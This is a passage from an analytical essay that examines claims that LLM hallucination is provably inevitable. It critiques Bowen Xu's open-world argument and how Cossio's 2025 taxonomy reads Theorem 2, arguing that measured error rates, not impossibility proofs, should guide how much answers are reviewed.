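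Bowen Xu's argument is closer to the errors people see than one that constructs a truth to defeat the model, because our world does change. But the lack of a guarantee shows only that errors are always possible. With enough new tasks an error becomes very likely, and how soon depends on the error rate. If each answer independently has a one in a million chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in a million answers is about 63 per cent. If the chance is one in ten, an error is more likely than not within seven answers. The argument doesn't distinguish between these two systems.

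He concedes that "I don't know" would avoid many errors, but he doesn't want a machine that answers only what it has memorized. If we tell it that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself, it should be able to work out 1 × 2. He also doubts that a second model trained to detect errors would solve the problem, since the detector has to generalize too. That is a good objection to a trained detector, but a program that checks whether a cited court case is in a complete database doesn't have to generalize.

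Bowen Xu extends his conclusion to people and thinks we should tolerate some hallucination, as we tolerate optical illusions. His most specific claim about language models is that some of their errors look absurd because they represent information in ways people can't follow. He suggests building systems on representations closer to human concepts, so that people can at least understand the mistakes. His argument from the open world doesn't establish the claim about representations, which researchers would have to test on real models.

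### A published claim, checked from start to finish

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) includes a table that pairs each theorem of Xu and colleagues with an implication for real models. The entry for Theorem 2 describes hallucination as "a persistent challenge across a vast range of inputs for any LLM".

Cossio states the theorem correctly in the neighbouring column. For any list of models that a program can produce, there exists a computable truth under which every model on the list errs on infinitely many inputs. The implication omits "there exists", so it reads as a claim about the truth we actually have.

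The meaning of "hallucination" also changes between the columns. Cossio uses the word for plausible but nonfactual content. In the theorem, it covers any output except the one correct string, so even a blank or a correct answer in different words counts as a hallucination. Proving that a model makes infinitely many errors in the theorem's sense doesn't show that it ever produces a plausible falsehood.

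The proof also assumes that the models always finish, appear on a list that a program can produce, and must answer. Current chatbots roughly meet the first two conditions, but they can decline to answer, so "any LLM" is too broad if only false statements count as hallucinations.

The substitution test gives a similar result. The theorem also covers a lookup table, though the table's errors may all be blanks, and a similar argument applies to Maria if she must answer from memory. The theorem therefore gives no reason to trust people more than models, although Cossio later calls human oversight "paramount".

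In the proof of Theorem 2, the correct answers are chosen to differ from the models' own. Chatbot users ask about birthdays, recipes and tax forms, and the answers to those questions don't depend on what a list of models outputs. As with program checkers, proving that a system must fail in some case doesn't show whether it fails in a particular one.

Even if a chatbot errs on infinitely many real questions, its users may not run into any of the errors, since they could all fall on questions too long for anyone to ask. The phrase "a vast range of inputs" suggests that users will run into them.

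Other evidence could still support Cossio's claim. Kalai and Vempala's theorem gives an error rate for facts that appear once in the training data, but only for a calibrated model, so it doesn't cover every chatbot either. Measurements are more useful because they can show whether errors are common in a particular model on a particular kind of task. Cossio's survey describes several leaderboards that track model performance, including one for hallucinations from the company Vectara.

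Cossio recommends error detection and human review, especially where accuracy is critical, which is sensible for models that often make mistakes. But Theorem 2 would also hold for a model that gave one wrong answer in a trillion, and reviewing every answer from that model would usually be a waste of time. The case for review therefore has to rest on measured error rates and the harm a mistake would do. The only implication of Theorem 2 that Cossio's table could include is that, for any list of models that a program can produce, someone can define a set of correct answers under which they all keep making errors.
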